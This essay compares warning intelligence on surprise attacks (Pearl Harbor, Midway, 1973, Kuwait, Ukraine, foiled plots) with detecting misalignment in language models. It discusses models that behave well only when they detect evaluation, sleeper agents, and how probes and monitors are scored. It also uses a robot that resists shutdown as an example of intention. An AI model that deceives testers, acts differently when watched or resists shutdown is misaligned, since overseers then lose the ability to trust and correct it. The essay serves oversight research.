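# Reading an AI model's plans versus watching its behaviour as warning of misalignment

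## The argument that warning requires access to plans

Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work concerned with judging whether an adversary is preparing a hostile act, early enough for someone to respond. Its classic problem is an army visibly massing at a border, which could mean either an invasion or a bluff. People who oversee artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, may pass every safety test its developers run. It may have passed because it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the ends its developers and users want, or because it is misaligned but behaves well only while the tests last.

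One possible lesson from the history of surprise attack is that observers cannot establish what an adversary intends from outward signs alone and need a source with access to its decision-making. If the same is true of AI, overseers would have to read a model's internal plans, since its behaviour might not reveal them.

### Warning, indicators and inside sources

Much of the vocabulary comes from Cynthia Grabo, who spent some thirty years as a warning analyst for the US government. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) describes warning as a product of reasoning, a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late, and says that no warning exists until it has reached the person who must act on it. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo (1987) separates strategic warning, which leaves decision-makers time for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attacking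 forces are already moving or cannot be called back. A warning, then, is a judgement that a harmful act is coming, delivered early enough for someone to act.

Analysts build such judgements from indicators. In Grabo's strict usage an indicator is a step that an adversary would be expected to take before attacking, and an "indication" is evidence that the step is under way. She concedes that many non-specialists blur the two, and in the looser usage an indicator is any observable sign from which someone infers an intention. One example is the set of field hospitals that Russia put up near Ukraine's border in February 2022, which *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) counts as a tactical warning of the invasion. A coding agent's attempt to switch off its own activity log would also be an indicator in this looser sense.

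An inside source is a person, document or intercept that reveals the adversary's decision directly. Grabo gives the examples of a hidden microphone in the conference room and an agent who can get the minutes, and calls such access the highest goal of every espionage service. It would make a great deal of lesser information unnecessary. But she also thought it unlikely to be available and easily lost, which leaves analysts to infer the decision from its visible effects.

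### Capabilities and intentions

This argument draws on an old distinction between what an adversary can do and what he means to do. According to a military precept, intelligence should estimate only the first. Grabo accepts this for the field commander, who must prepare for whatever the enemy could attempt. But governments want to know whether war is coming, and she thinks intentions can be judged. She finds it ridiculous to imagine the German High Command in the spring of 1944 looking across the Channel at the Allied build-up and wondering whether it was only a bluff. States do not usually assemble a huge force without expecting to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single evidence of intent. Capabilities are also harder to measure than the precept assumes. By her account, intelligence services have usually underestimated the forces in a build-up.

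The strategist Azar Gat puts more weight on how easily people explain away a visible build-up. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, a 2024 paper from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, he collects the innocent explanations that victims of surprise attack have given for the troops in front of them: the other side was threatening war to extract a concession, putting on a show for its own public, deploying to defend itself against an attack it feared, or holding an exercise.

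AI developers ask a similar pair of questions. They use capability tests to check whether a model could, say, break into a server, and alignment tests to check whether it would do so when given the chance. The analogy with armies is loose in one respect. Grabo's inference from build-up to intent relies on the build-up being costly and unusual, but a model usually picks up dangerous skills as a by-product of general training, at no extra cost. Those skills are therefore little evidence of what the model will do with them, and weaker evidence of intent than a military build-up would be.

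### What there is to observe in a language model

A language model takes in text broken into small units and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with every input. The model's weights, which are numbers fixed during training, determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. After the last layer, the model outputs a little more text, and the process repeats.

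Black-box, or behavioural, evidence comes only from a system's inputs, outputs and actions, while white-box, or internal, evidence comes from its activations and weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how a developer trained and deployed the system, including its data, documentation and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum any audit needs, because querying a system shows how it behaves.

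Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text without touching the activations, so on a strict definition it is behaviour. But it also resembles an inside source, because it purports to show how the model reached its decision. Its value as a source depends on its faithfulness, which *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) defines as the degree to which stated reasoning accurately reflects the computation that produced the output. A related property, monitorability, is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict something of interest, such as misbehaviour. In Grabo's terms, the chain of thought resembles the minutes of the meeting, which someone may have edited. The activations are closer to a recording from the microphone, though nobody can fully interpret them.

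This research often uses two tools, probes and monitors. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception. A monitor is any system that reads a model's actions, reasoning or activations and flags suspect cases. To test these tools, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they deliberately train models to have particular faults. These are called model organisms. One well-known type is the sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then behaves harmfully.

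### How to score a detector

Most detectors score each case for suspicion, and a single percentage of correct answers is a poor way to grade them. Gat repeats an illustration from Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts peace every day. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days in a row but is useless as a source of warning.

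Two better measures are common in the literature. One is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a detector scores four deceptive answers at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones at 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The deceptive answer has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

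The other measure is recall, the share of bad cases the detector catches, at a fixed rate of false alarms. In the example, allowing no false alarms requires a threshold just above 0.7, and the detector then catches two of the four deceptive answers, a recall of 50%. Allowing a false alarm rate of one in five lowers the threshold to just above 0.5 and raises recall to 75%.

Detectors with the same AUROC can catch different shares of deceptive answers at the same false-alarm rate. A second detector might score one honest answer above three of the four deceptive ones and rank everything else correctly. It would also rank seventeen of the twenty pairs correctly, so its AUROC would again be 0.85. With no false alarms allowed, it would catch only one of the four deceptive answers.

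For a system in heavy use, a detector's performance at low false-positive rates matters most. If 100 of a million conversations involve deception, a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 50 of them but also flags 9,999 harmless conversations, so about one alarm in 200 is real. Warning analysts would recognise this as the "cry-wolf" problem, in which repeated false alerts lead people to disbelieve the true one.

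### The argument in three premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Those who foresaw a concealed human plan did so only through a source inside the decision.
2. From the outside, a misaligned model can look just like an aligned one, as a deceptive adversary can look peaceful.
3. A misaligned model has something like a plan inside it, and overseers can read it.

Therefore, to have warning of misalignment, overseers must read the model's plans.

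In support of the historical premise, Gat lists thirteen twentieth-century wars that began with an attempt at strategic surprise, and the attempt succeeded in all thirteen. American intelligence did announce the Russian invasion of Ukraine in advance, naming a date that was two days off, and Gat infers that the information may have come from a senior Russian source. He does not claim, however, that warning can come only from access to plans. In his reply to a critique by Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, he writes that advance warning is not a question of all or nothing.

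*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal version of the premise about outward resemblance by treating alignment testing as a problem of inference. Let A be the hypothesis that a model is aligned, B the hypothesis that it is not, and D any record that a given set of tests could produce. If P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every such D, then no rule that uses only test records can tell A from B, even if an aligned and a misaligned model would behave very differently outside the tests.

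Evaluation awareness makes such a match plausible. A model may pick up cues that it is being tested, and its behaviour may depend on them. On Santos-Grueiro's definition, a cue need only carry some information about whether a test is going on. If a model's behaviour depends on such cues, and given assumptions about how flexible that behaviour can be and how much the tester can observe, good conduct in a finite set of tests shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that comply under those tests. To show that such models can exist, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, so that it complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly. The construction does not require scheming, because a model that has merely overfitted to the look of tests would produce the same test results as one that behaves well in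 them to serve some other end.

A similar case has occurred in practice. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of a model with near-zero rates of misbehaviour in its evaluations. The model's internals showed that it had often recognised that it was being evaluated. This makes the low rates harder to interpret, though it does not show that the model would have misbehaved otherwise.

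The premise that people can read a model's plans assumes both that the model has a plan, in a sense of the word that still needs defining, and that people can get access to it. The research organisation FAR.AI argues for the second claim in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). It argues that black-box methods cannot reach knowledge that a model holds but does not express, whereas white-box methods can draw on the model's own representations. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) points to earlier findings that activations contain detectable signals of truth and falsehood. However, a signal that a statement is false reveals much less than a plan would.

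The claim that warning requires access to plans does not depend on this last premise, that plans can be read. If the other two premises establish that nothing short of access to the plan is enough, and the plan turns out to be unreadable, then warning of misalignment is impossible. The last premise matters because, if it is true, research into reading plans could make warning possible.

### Warning of what, and how strong a claim

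"Detecting misalignment" can mean at least three tasks, and the argument may hold for one and fail for another.

Monitoring a coding agent for harmful acts is the task closest to military warning. The monitor can succeed without knowing why the agent acts as it does, as long as it raises the alarm before the damage is complete and does not overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

By contrast, an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal can investigate even when no act is imminent. The auditor may have weeks, can run the same scenario many times, and needs only one solid demonstration of the goal.

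Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder, because the claim covers everything the model might do in untested situations. Santos-Grueiro's result applies directly to this claim, since a clean test record is the evidence developers would most like to cite for it. Access to the model's internals does not solve the problem either. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, observes that someone who searches a model for circuits that produce deception and finds none may have missed them.

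The word "must" in the conclusion also needs care, because internal access could be necessary, sufficient or merely useful for warning. It is necessary if no warning is possible without it, sufficient if whoever has it will be warned, and useful if it improves the odds. Grabo's *Strategic Warning* describes a case in which access was not sufficient. The Dutch had a source in German counterintelligence who told them nearly every date Hitler set for attacking them, including the final one, but they ignored him.

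Much of the writing in favour of internal access argues that it helps, without claiming that it is necessary. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and the FAR.AI team calls white-box methods the more promising path. Even if black-box evidence were insufficient, it would not follow that white-box evidence is necessary, because records of how a developer trained the model might fill the gap. Santos-Grueiro comes closer to claiming necessity when he argues that verifying alignment would require information beyond inputs and outputs, but catching a misaligned act in time requires less than verifying alignment.

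A single counterexample would also refute the claim that warning requires access to plans, though not the weaker claim that access is useful. A counterexample to the historical premise would be a concealed plan that somebody foresaw by assessment alone, and Barnea believes that intelligence services have foreseen such plans this way more than once.

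## Whether past warnings depended on a source inside the decision

The history of surprise attack includes at least two good counterexamples to the premise that people can foresee a concealed plan only if they have a source inside the decision. The premise may still hold in most cases, and someone choosing how to watch an AI model would want to know what usually happens.

The premise is about whether anyone foresaw an attack, not whether anyone in charge acted on the warning. An analyst who gave a correct warning did foresee the attack, even if the leader ignored it and was surprised.

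### Pearl Harbor and Midway

The best military evidence for the premise comes from two occasions, six months apart, when the US Navy faced Japan. In the autumn of 1941 US Navy analysts could tell that Japan was preparing for war. On 27 November the Navy warned its commanders that Japanese forces seemed poised for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". Copple also reports that Japanese diplomats destroyed their codes, the fleet changed its radio call signs, and the carriers bound for Hawaii went silent while stations on land sent false traffic. The American intelligence officer tracking the carriers took their silence to mean that they were still in home waters. An hour before the attack, radar on Oahu picked up the incoming aircraft, but the officer on duty told the operators that the planes were American bombers.

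These signs showed that war was near, but the Navy's analysts in Hawaii expected it to begin in Malaya. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the raid. The codebreakers broke JN-25, a key naval code, only after the attack and months of further work, according to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*.

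By May 1942 American codebreakers could read parts of the Japanese navy's coded messages. *A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 2017), an official history, describes decrypted messages that contained the Japanese order of battle and the timetable for an attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020), written in 1944, dates one crucial message to 14 May, three weeks before the attack it announced for 4 June. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had his carriers waiting.

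Even then the codebreakers did not have the whole plan. They could read only a small part of what they intercepted, as Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) explains, and the messages gave the target only as "AF". To check their guess that AF was Midway, they had the garrison report by radio, in plain English, that it was short of fresh water. They then intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Researchers who interpret a model's activations have a similar problem, and they sometimes test their interpretations in a similar way, by changing an input and checking whether the internal signal changes as they predicted.

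The political scientist Ariel Levite based a general thesis on this contrast in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He argued that Midway differed from Pearl Harbor because the Americans had direct evidence of the enemy's plan. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, later compared the same two battles and reached a similar view, but added that commanders must be willing to accept the evidence.

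Betts argued in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that a lack of warning was seldom the main problem in the great surprise attacks. Leaders received warnings and disbelieved them, as Stalin did before the German invasion of 1941. Betts answered Levite's book in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989).

Midway is a poor case for settling this dispute because the two navies were already at war. Gat's INSS paper excludes surprise attacks made during a war because their results are mixed, whereas he finds no failures among those that start one. By May 1942 Nimitz already expected Japan to attack somewhere. He needed to know where and when, and he had to trust the people telling him, some of whom had failed to foresee Pearl Harbor. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) credits that trust for much of the outcome. The comparison is good evidence that an inside source can supply the place and date of an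 attack, but weak evidence that observers need such a source to judge that an attack is coming.

### Israel in 1973 and Kuwait in 1990

On 5 October 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Israeli military intelligence circulated a paper with a long list of signs that both armies had finished preparing for war. Five of its six senior analysts on the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely. But the paper's fortieth paragraph put the probability of an Egyptian attack at "low", and the ministers and generals who read it did not know that most of the analysts disagreed.

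The low estimate rested on what Israeli officers called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not fight until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Copple describes how Egypt encouraged complacency by holding exercises near the Suez Canal every year from the late 1960s, so that a surge of troops in the autumn came to look routine. Two days before the attack, Egypt also announced the release of 20,000 reservists.

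Israel also had an agent, Ashraf Marwan, who was the son-in-law of one Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and an adviser to the next, Anwar Sadat. Riedel, in *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy*, recounts that Marwan handed over Egypt's war plans and reported in 1972 that Sadat now intended a limited war, for which the Concept was irrelevant. In August 1973 he described a three-person meeting at which Sadat told the Saudi king that he would attack that autumn. Military intelligence kept to the Concept, which Marwan's own earlier documents had helped to establish. He had also given a precise warning of an attack in the spring of 1973 that never came, and afterwards the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, trusted his reports less.

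Marwan, Israel's best inside source, gave his last warning the day before the attack, and he based it partly on an indicator. He was abroad when Sadat gave the order to attack and did not know about it. An acquaintance told him that Egypt was rerouting its airliners to Libya, and because he knew the war plans, he understood that an attack was coming. He got the hour wrong because he did not know that Sadat and the Syrian president had agreed on a different one.

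The country's leaders were also relying on another source. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises research by Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of international relations, on the "special means of collection". These were reportedly battery-operated devices attached to telephone and cable lines buried outside Cairo, and they could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. The devices were off, but Dayan and the army's chief of staff believed they were on and had picked up nothing useful. One had fallen into Egyptian hands some months earlier, and officials had restricted the use of the rest. Only Zeira, the head of military intelligence, could authorise turning them on, and he refused his officers' requests until the morning of the attack.

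Silence from a source is reassuring only if the source is working. Suppose a minister who has seen the troop movements puts the chance of war at 30%. He believes the devices would detect a coming attack nine times in ten and would never raise a false alarm. If he hears nothing, his estimate should fall to 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4%. But if the devices are off, their silence carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 30%. The numbers are invented, but Israel's leaders made this kind of mistake when they discounted visible signs of war because they trusted devices that were off. An AI developer could repeat it by relaxing other checks because a monitor on the model's activations has raised no alarm, without knowing whether the monitor would detect the fault.

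Some of Israel's preparations required neither a spy nor a prediction of the attack. In the week before the war, the army responded to the visible build-up by sending an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Military intelligence still thought war unlikely. Gat thinks that this step, together with moving a reserve brigade's base forward earlier in the year, saved the Golan. Riedel gives much of the credit to the last warning from Marwan, a spy, which led Israel to begin mobilising the next morning. The reinforcements and the warning probably both mattered.

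Kuwait is a clearer counterexample to the premise. In July 1990, American satellites saw Iraq massing troops on the Kuwaiti border. As Gat recounts, the United States, Kuwait and Israeli military intelligence all believed that Saddam Hussein was posturing to win a disputed oil field. Charles Allen, the US national intelligence officer for warning, disagreed. In late July he issued a formal warning of war that put the chance of an Iraqi attack at better than even, and on 1 August, the day before the invasion, he warned that an attack was imminent. He based his judgment on the visible Iraqi force and the supplies behind it. Senior officials gave more weight to Arab leaders who assured them that Saddam was bluffing.

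Gat rightly counts Kuwait as a successful surprise, since Washington did not act. But Allen foresaw the invasion, and the five Israeli analysts foresaw the attack in their own case. Neither example establishes how reliable such judgements are, because someone who reads war into every large exercise will eventually be right. A fair test would also count the attacks the same analysts predicted that never came.

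### Having the plan without knowing the decision

A state may draw up plans that it never carries out, so even a genuine plan from an inside source may not show whether the state will act on it.

Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish General Staff, spent years passing documents to the CIA, including plans for martial law. He fled Poland in early November 1981, fearing exposure. On 13 December the government imposed martial law, which surprised American officials. They had known a good deal about how a crackdown would work, but not whether or when General Jaruzelski would order one, and much of their attention was on a possible Soviet invasion.

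Israel had a similar gap before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli officials had obtained the plan, code-named Jericho Wall, and fourteen months before the attack they dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative", according to Copple. They thought it beyond Hamas's abilities and implausible given how Israel would respond. Hamas also rehearsed a large border incursion, consistent with the plan, in exercises that it televised. In Gat's account, Israeli military intelligence took these exercises as a way of keeping Hamas's fighters ready. Israel had no informer among the thousands of men who spent the night before the attack preparing for it. An informer might have changed the outcome, but someone would still have had to believe him. *Bringing Politics Back In*, an article on the attack, argues that the worldviews and priorities of political leaders explain whether they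 challenge, discount or ignore the warnings they receive.

Ukraine is the modern case in which warning worked best, so it matters where the warning came from. Later reporting makes Gat's guess that there was a senior Russian source less likely. Shaun Walker of the *Guardian* interviewed more than 100 insiders for an account that the Taipei Times reprinted in 2026. By this account, the American and British services combined satellite images of troop movements, intercepted military communications, and signs that pro-Russian groups were making preparations inside Ukraine. None of the military intercepts mentioned an invasion, but some concerned actions that would have made little sense without one. "No human source detected," said one person who had seen the intelligence.

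That remark does not rule out an inside source, because an intercept can be one. Two of Walker's interviewees pointed to intercepts from the Main Operations Directorate, the unit of the Russian general staff that drafts war plans. By January 2022 the Americans had learned that airborne troops would land at Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv, and that Russia planned to assassinate President Zelenskiy. Watching troop movements would not have revealed these plans. The journalist Bob Woodward has also written of a human source in the Kremlin, though Walker thinks human sources more likely corroborated the plan than supplied its core. Ukraine is therefore not a clear example of a warning based on indicators alone.

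Even with this access, Washington and London had a reasonably clear picture of the war plan in December 2021 but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. They relied on judgement instead. William Burns, the CIA director, had returned from Moscow in November with a gut feeling that Putin would invade, and when President Biden asked him for a yes or no, he said yes. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision to launch it.

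The French looked at the same deployments and reached a different conclusion. "We had all the same information about the troops at the border," said Etienne de Poncins, France's ambassador in Kyiv, but he added that the two sides disagreed about what was in Putin's head. French analysts thought that Russia would lose far too much by conquering Ukraine and that Putin had other options. Polish intelligence saw ill-equipped recruits in Belarus and took them for a diversion. The comparison between Washington and Paris is imperfect, because the Americans often concealed where their most sensitive reports came from before sharing them, and some Europeans, remembering the false case for invading Iraq in 2003, were reluctant to take them on trust.

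A source close to Putin could also have been honest and wrong. Only a handful of Russians knew about the plan until a couple of weeks before the invasion. Walker's sources say that the foreign minister, the president's spokesman and Dmitry Kozak, a deputy chief of staff who handled Ukraine, were not among them. Kozak spoke often with Zelenskiy's chief of staff, and if he dismissed the American warnings in those conversations, he probably believed it. An agent in any of these men's offices might have reported in good faith that no invasion was coming. The services that did know the plan adopted some of the planners' errors, relying too heavily on Russia's own estimates of its forces and expecting Kyiv to fall within weeks.

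Ukraine's leaders were hard to convince even with a direct report. In February its border guards intercepted a message from a Chechen commander in Belarus saying his men would soon be in Kyiv. Officials showed Zelenskiy the recording, but he remained unconvinced.

The table sets the military and political cases side by side.

| Case | Access to the plan or decision | Visible indicators | Warning | Response |
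|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Diplomatic messages only | War near, target unclear | Of war in general | Commanders waited for clearer signs |
| Midway, 1942 | Partly decrypted naval messages | Secondary to the decrypts | Date and target | Nimitz had his carriers waiting |
| Israel, 1973 | Agent close to Sadat; listening devices switched off | Preparations complete on both fronts | From Marwan the day before; from analysts, but not passed on | Golan reinforced; mobilisation late |
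| Poland, 1981 | Plans for martial law | Long political crisis | None in time | None |
| Kuwait, 1990 | None known | Build-up in full view | From Allen, about a week ahead | Washington did not act |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Probably intercepted plans; no proof of a decision | Build-up in full view | From the US and Britain, months ahead | Kyiv, Paris and Berlin doubted it |
| Gaza border, 2023 | Attack plan, but no informer | Televised rehearsals | No effective warning | Forces unprepared |

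### Foiled terrorist plots

An army is hard to hide, so outside observers have evidence to examine. A few people planning a bombing leave far fewer traces, so the premise that warnings depended on a source inside the decision is more plausible in such cases.

In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders thwarted 128 of them, 89 inside the United States. In 66 of those 89, or 74%, the authorities had help from informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Wiretaps and internet monitoring contributed to only 11. Dahl concludes that authorities usually stop a plot by learning precisely what the plotters are up to, and seldom because a skilled analyst connects scattered clues.

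But the figure of 66 combines two kinds of evidence. An informant inside a group can report its plan, whereas a member of the public who calls the police may have seen only something odd. In January 2006 several men asked a shop in New Jersey to copy a videotape onto a DVD. On the tape, an employee saw them chanting and firing what he took to be automatic rifles, and he called the police the next day. He had no source inside the group, but his report led the FBI to place two informants in it. The informants established what the men intended, and one recorded more than 100 hours of conversation. The FBI eventually arrested the men for plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base.

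Officials can also stop a plot without learning the plan. Chance encounters with police or border officers helped stop eight of the domestic plots. In December 1999, a customs agent in Washington State became suspicious of Ahmed Ressam, the would-be "Millennium bomber", as he tried to enter the country. Her suspicion was enough to lead to his arrest, even though she had not predicted his plot.

Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a study from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, including the successful ones. Of these, 82% were wholly or partly foiled. The main means was surveillance in 36.2% of the foiled cases, an informant in 28.7%, a tip from the community in 13.8% and a tip from a relative in 3.2%.

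The share of these cases that relied on an inside source is about 29% if only informants count, and about 82% if every case of surveillance and every tip also counts. The published percentages cannot narrow that range because they don't separate surveillance that reveals a plan, such as a tapped call in which a plotter describes it, from surveillance of outward behaviour, such as watching him buy chemicals.

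Two other findings in the same study support the premise. Of the 114 plots with enough information on timing, the authorities discovered 61 when the plotters were first communicating their intent. Lone attackers also did better than teams, with 63.2% of those classed as definite or possible loners having some success. The study defines lone attackers as having no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators. When an attacker confides in nobody, the authorities have no informant to recruit and no conversation to record. A model that reasons without writing anything down would resemble the lone attacker more than the conspirators.

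Inside access also has difficulties in these cases. Authorities let 12 of the plots they had known about from the first communication of intent run to the final stage, and in most of these an undercover officer supplied fake bombs or weapons. Critics call some such cases entrapment, and it can be hard to say how far the suspect would have gone without the officer's help. A suspect's own words can also leave the intention unclear. In 2002, one of six men from near Buffalo, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp wrote in an e-mail that "the next meal will be very huge". The FBI arrested the men, but investigators found no firm evidence that they intended an attack.

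### Cases missing from the record

Gat's thirteen successes in thirteen attempts are weaker evidence than they look, because a warning that works may prevent the attack and so keep it off the list. Suppose states plan 100 surprise attacks. Defenders detect 40 and mobilise, and the attackers call off 38 of those. The other 60 go ahead undetected. Historians will then count 62 attacks, of which 60 (97%) achieved surprise, even though defenders had warning of 40 of the original 100.

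Gat replies to this objection that historians know twentieth-century wars well and should not assume a hidden stock of failed surprise attacks. He adds that even if attackers can wait for a better moment, an unbroken run of successes is astonishing. The first reply has some force against attacks that took place and failed, but much less against attacks that were called off, since a cancelled invasion may leave little evidence except a build-up that came to nothing. The run of successes is also roughly what one would expect if attackers watch the defender's readiness and go ahead only when it is low. Marwan's apparently mistaken warning of spring 1973 is an example. Israel raised its readiness that year and no attack came in the spring, but the outcome alone cannot show whether Marwan was wrong or Egypt postponed.

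The terrorism figures have the opposite gap, because Dahl studied only failed plots and, as he acknowledges, cannot tell whether informants were just as common around successful ones. According to *American jihadi terrorism* (2016), few studies have compared the two groups quantitatively. The START study includes both, but it too relies on public sources, which probably overrepresent plots involving informants. A plot that ends in a trial leaves a court record describing how the FBI got inside it, while a plot that someone quietly abandons after a visit from the police may leave no record. According to War Room, a US Army War College publication, thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention.

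Secrecy affects the military cases too. Intelligence services conceal their sources for decades, so "no inside source" often means only that none has become public. That applies to the invasion of Kuwait and, as the competing accounts show, to the invasion of Ukraine.

### How much of "only" survives

Not all past warnings depended on a source inside the decision. Allen predicted the invasion of Kuwait from the military build-up, and most of the senior Israeli analysts correctly interpreted the preparations for war in 1973. Future disclosures could weaken either example, but nothing known so far does.

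The evidence better supports a narrower claim. When a warning was specific enough to name a date or a target, and people with authority acted on it, it usually relied on some inside access. Examples are Midway, Marwan's last warning and the American preparations over Ukraine. This is probably because indicators tend to show that an attack is possible long before they show when it will come, and because leaders find a report of the enemy's own plan harder to explain away than a column of trucks. But the armoured brigade on the Golan shows that a government can prepare on visible capabilities alone, if it can tolerate being wrong.

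The step from "usually" to "must" also fails because access to a plan often left the decision unknown. Israel had the plan before the attack of 7 October but thought it was fantasy. In Poland, the Americans had the plans but did not know whether anyone would carry them out. Over Ukraine, they reached the right judgement by combining the plan with troop movements and an estimate of Putin himself. In none of the three cases could a source replace a judgement about whether the plan would be carried out.

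## What it means for an AI model to have a plan or an intent

The philosopher Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that the word "plan" can mean an abstract scheme, which anyone might write down, or the state of mind of someone who has settled on carrying it out. The Americans who had the plans for martial law in Poland had the scheme, but did not know whether Jaruzelski had decided to use it. The premise that a misaligned model has a plan that overseers can read is about the state of mind, or whatever corresponds to it in a model. A language model can write out a scheme for stealing data because a novelist asked for one, and an overseer who found the scheme would learn little about what the model was going to do.

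### Intention as commitment

In Bratman's account, people settle in advance on what they will do, and these plans guide their conduct and coordinate it over time. Intentions are typically parts of such plans, which makes them different from desires. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both, because a person's intentions should be jointly achievable given what he believes. Bratman adds in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that intentions resist reconsideration.

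The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention to do something later from the intention with which someone is already acting. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, and only later type a sentence with the intention of finishing the review. A warning analyst wants to discover the first kind, because it exists before the act.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-developed definition of intention for artificial agents, though it covers only the intention with which an agent acts. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

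In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 100 − 40 = 60, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he would get the payout whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would be better, at 100 rather than 60, so he intended to get the payout. If the car would be destroyed whatever he did, burning the garage would still be better, at 60 rather than 0, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that the fire would destroy it.

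The formal version compares expected utilities. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. Leaving aside a refinement for chance events, the agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. The condition about smaller sets keeps out side effects. Guaranteeing both the payout and the destruction of the car would also make Bob leave the garage alone, but the payout is enough by itself. The definition does count the steps towards a goal as intended. If a robot resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee, it intends to stay on.

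This definition depends on the agent's own beliefs and preferences, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore also offer a behavioural test, which involves fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and only changes its behaviour when it gains from it. In one trial they told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana straight away, it simply agreed, but when the user mentioned an apple, it went on hinting. By this test, which does not require looking at the model's activations, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana". Behaviour can therefore establish some intentions, at least when the model has no reason to hide them.

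Another trial had a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised them all along and become more cautious when the user named it. The behaviour fits both explanations, but a record of what the model represented internally during the first translation might show which is right.

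### What a reader might find inside a model

Finding a dangerous concept in a model's activations would not show what the model intends. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition would not show the model's intent, because a model that represents a war could believe that the war has happened or have it as a goal.

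Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are usually inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the inactive ones in the weights. This gives four things to distinguish when looking for warning of misalignment.

| What a reader might find | Where it could reside | How an overseer could reach it |
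|---|---|---|
| Belief: the model represents something as true | Weights when stored, activations when in use, sometimes written reasoning | Probes, or questions put without pressure |
| Goal: an outcome the model acts to bring about | Weights if training instilled it, the prompt if someone assigned it | Tests that fix the outcome, training records, perhaps activations |
| Plan being formed now: steps the model has settled on, which guide what it does next | Activations, written reasoning, saved notes | Reading the reasoning or notes, monitoring activations during the run |
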